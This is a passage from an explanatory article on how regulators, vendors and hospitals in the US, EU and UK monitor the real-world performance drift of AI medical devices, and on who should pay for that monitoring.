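The FDA can order a manufacturer to study a device already on the market under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to the Paragon Health Institute (2025), a think tank, the FDA has said that this authority is limited and that the agency lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

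ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit US hospitals to an advisory group until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of data from devices in use. The results will appear on public dashboards. A Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), adds that ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratories.

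The project could expose faults that no single hospital would recognise, and ECRI's existing network for reporting problems could supply leads. But the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, and the volunteer hospitals will use only some of them. These hospitals may also monitor their tools better than most. The contract covers devices, so it excludes risk scores that the FDA does not regulate and may do little to prevent another case like the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

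Federal rules on health record software cover some of the tools that the FDA doesn't. Since January 2025, vendors of certified record systems have had to tell customers about the predictive tools they supply, including how they tested each tool and how they plan to keep it valid and up to date. These rules require disclosure and leave the monitoring to others. The health department later proposed to cut them back. ECRI's *AI resources* describes ECRI's February 2026 response to the proposal, HTI-5, which would remove more than half of the certification criteria, including requirements on decision support. A hospital that relies on these disclosures would be wise to require them in its contracts.

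Accreditation may influence hospitals more directly. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, worked with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, on guidance that appeared in September 2025. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* describes the guidance's main elements as risk-based management, governance by several professions and continuous monitoring. The guidance was voluntary when it appeared, so hospitals could ignore it without risking their accreditation.

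### EU and UK rules

The EU's AI Act places duties on both providers, who develop a system or sell it under their name, and deployers, such as hospitals. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment. The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life and report serious incidents. A hospital must use the system as instructed, assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

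The Act also deals with use drift, which is unusual in a law. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, disregard an output, and stop the system. However, it is easier to require a stop button by law than to ensure that a radiologist pays attention, and the Act does not require hospitals to measure how many planted errors their staff would catch.

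These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027 for these devices, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest. Emergency triage systems are on a separate list with an original start date of 2 August 2026, which the Commission proposed postponing to December 2027 at the latest. Hospitals that use triage tools therefore have the most reason to check which date now applies.

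The EU's older Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their products in use and to report a statistically significant rise in certain less serious incidents. Reporting such a rise suits drift better than a form for single events, provided that someone recognises and counts the incidents. The regulation is also broader than US device law, because software that informs treatment decisions generally needs an outside assessment.

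In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has enforced stronger rules since 16 June 2025. Manufacturers must have a written plan for collecting data on each device in use, and must analyse those data. They must report most serious incidents within 15 days, deaths within ten days and serious threats to public health within two. The rules cover medical devices in general and set no limit on how far an AI's accuracy may fall. Manufacturers don't have to follow the expert advice of the MHRA-hosted group that proposed warning and action levels for drift.

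In Britain, the NHS safety standard DCB0160 requires an organisation that introduces health software to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a record of hazards for as long as the software is in use. A hospital could list "the AI misses more cancers after a scanner upgrade" as a hazard and name the person who checks for it.

### Who should measure, and who should pay?

In a November 2026 brief, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, divided responsibility for clinical AI among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (described in Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Few people object to sharing responsibility in principle, but people disagree about who should pay for the monitoring.

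Hospitals argue that vendors should do the monitoring, because vendors sell the tools and only they can repair them. The American Hospital Association also wants the FDA to build on its existing rules and focus on the tools that could hurt patients most, according to 24x7. Two trade groups for device makers, AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, oppose new AI-specific monitoring rules. They say companies' quality systems already have to cover devices after sale, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. In its reply to an FDA paper on generative AI, the telehealth group ATA Action called for manufacturers to be accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

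The device makers are right that the duty already exists. But a company's quality system depends on the information it receives, and a hospital may never send the outcomes that would reveal a decline. In Aberdeen, Mia's maker could not have known from its own software that the scanners were about to change. A vendor also can't easily see that nurses have stopped reading its alerts. A hospital can see both, but it can't compare itself with 50 others or repair a closed model. A sensible contract would have the hospital supply scores and outcomes, and the vendor pay for much of the analysis and repair.

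The radiology societies support shared responsibility. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* repeats an earlier position that the designers and operators of AI are ultimately accountable for it. It also notes that liability for substandard care may extend to the developer and the hospital as well as the doctor.

The Paragon Health Institute opposes broad surveillance and wants regulators to focus on devices that give objective grounds for concern about the consistency of their outputs. Under its plan, some devices would be revalidated periodically, without hospitals seeing the code or manufacturers seeing patient data. Devices whose programming makes their outputs unpredictable would also have their results monitored in clinical use.

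There is a good statistical argument for monitoring only some devices. If a regulator tested 1,600 stable devices every month and each test had a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would have about 80 false alarms a month to investigate. But Paragon's way of selecting devices is weak, because a locked model looks perfectly consistent but can still go wrong when its surroundings change, as Mia did in Aberdeen. It would be safer to choose devices by how much harm an undetected error could do and how often their inputs change.

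### Small hospitals and the yearly review

The radiology societies' minimum of one evaluation a year is easy to understand and audit, but it would be slow as the only safeguard. If a scanner upgrade is equally likely on any date, a yearly review would find the resulting fault an average of six months after it began. A weekly count of recalls takes little work and would have revealed the Aberdeen problem much sooner. The yearly review is better used to check what recall counts don't measure, such as whether the AI is missing more cancers and whether staff still catch its mistakes.

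At a small hospital, even a careful yearly review may miss a decline in an AI tool's performance. By the earlier calculation, the hospital would need about 86 sepsis cases to have a good chance of noticing that its tool's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%. If it treats 20 patients with sepsis a year, collecting those cases would take more than four years. Small hospitals also have less money for monitoring. In the Black Book survey, they set aside a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets for AI governance, compared with 6.8% at large health systems. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have tested their models on their own patients.

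Requiring each small hospital to run its own monitoring programme would produce a lot of paperwork and little useful information. A small hospital can still do simple checks, such as counting alerts and missing inputs, and name someone who can stop the tool. To measure accuracy, however, it needs data from other hospitals' patients. CHAI plans a registry in which health systems share results on agreed measures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. Vanderbilt is developing VAMOS, an open-source platform, with partners such as Mass General Brigham. The partners named so far are large academic centres. Their results will help a 25-bed rural hospital only if its patients, equipment and staffing are similar enough, so these networks need to include small hospitals too.
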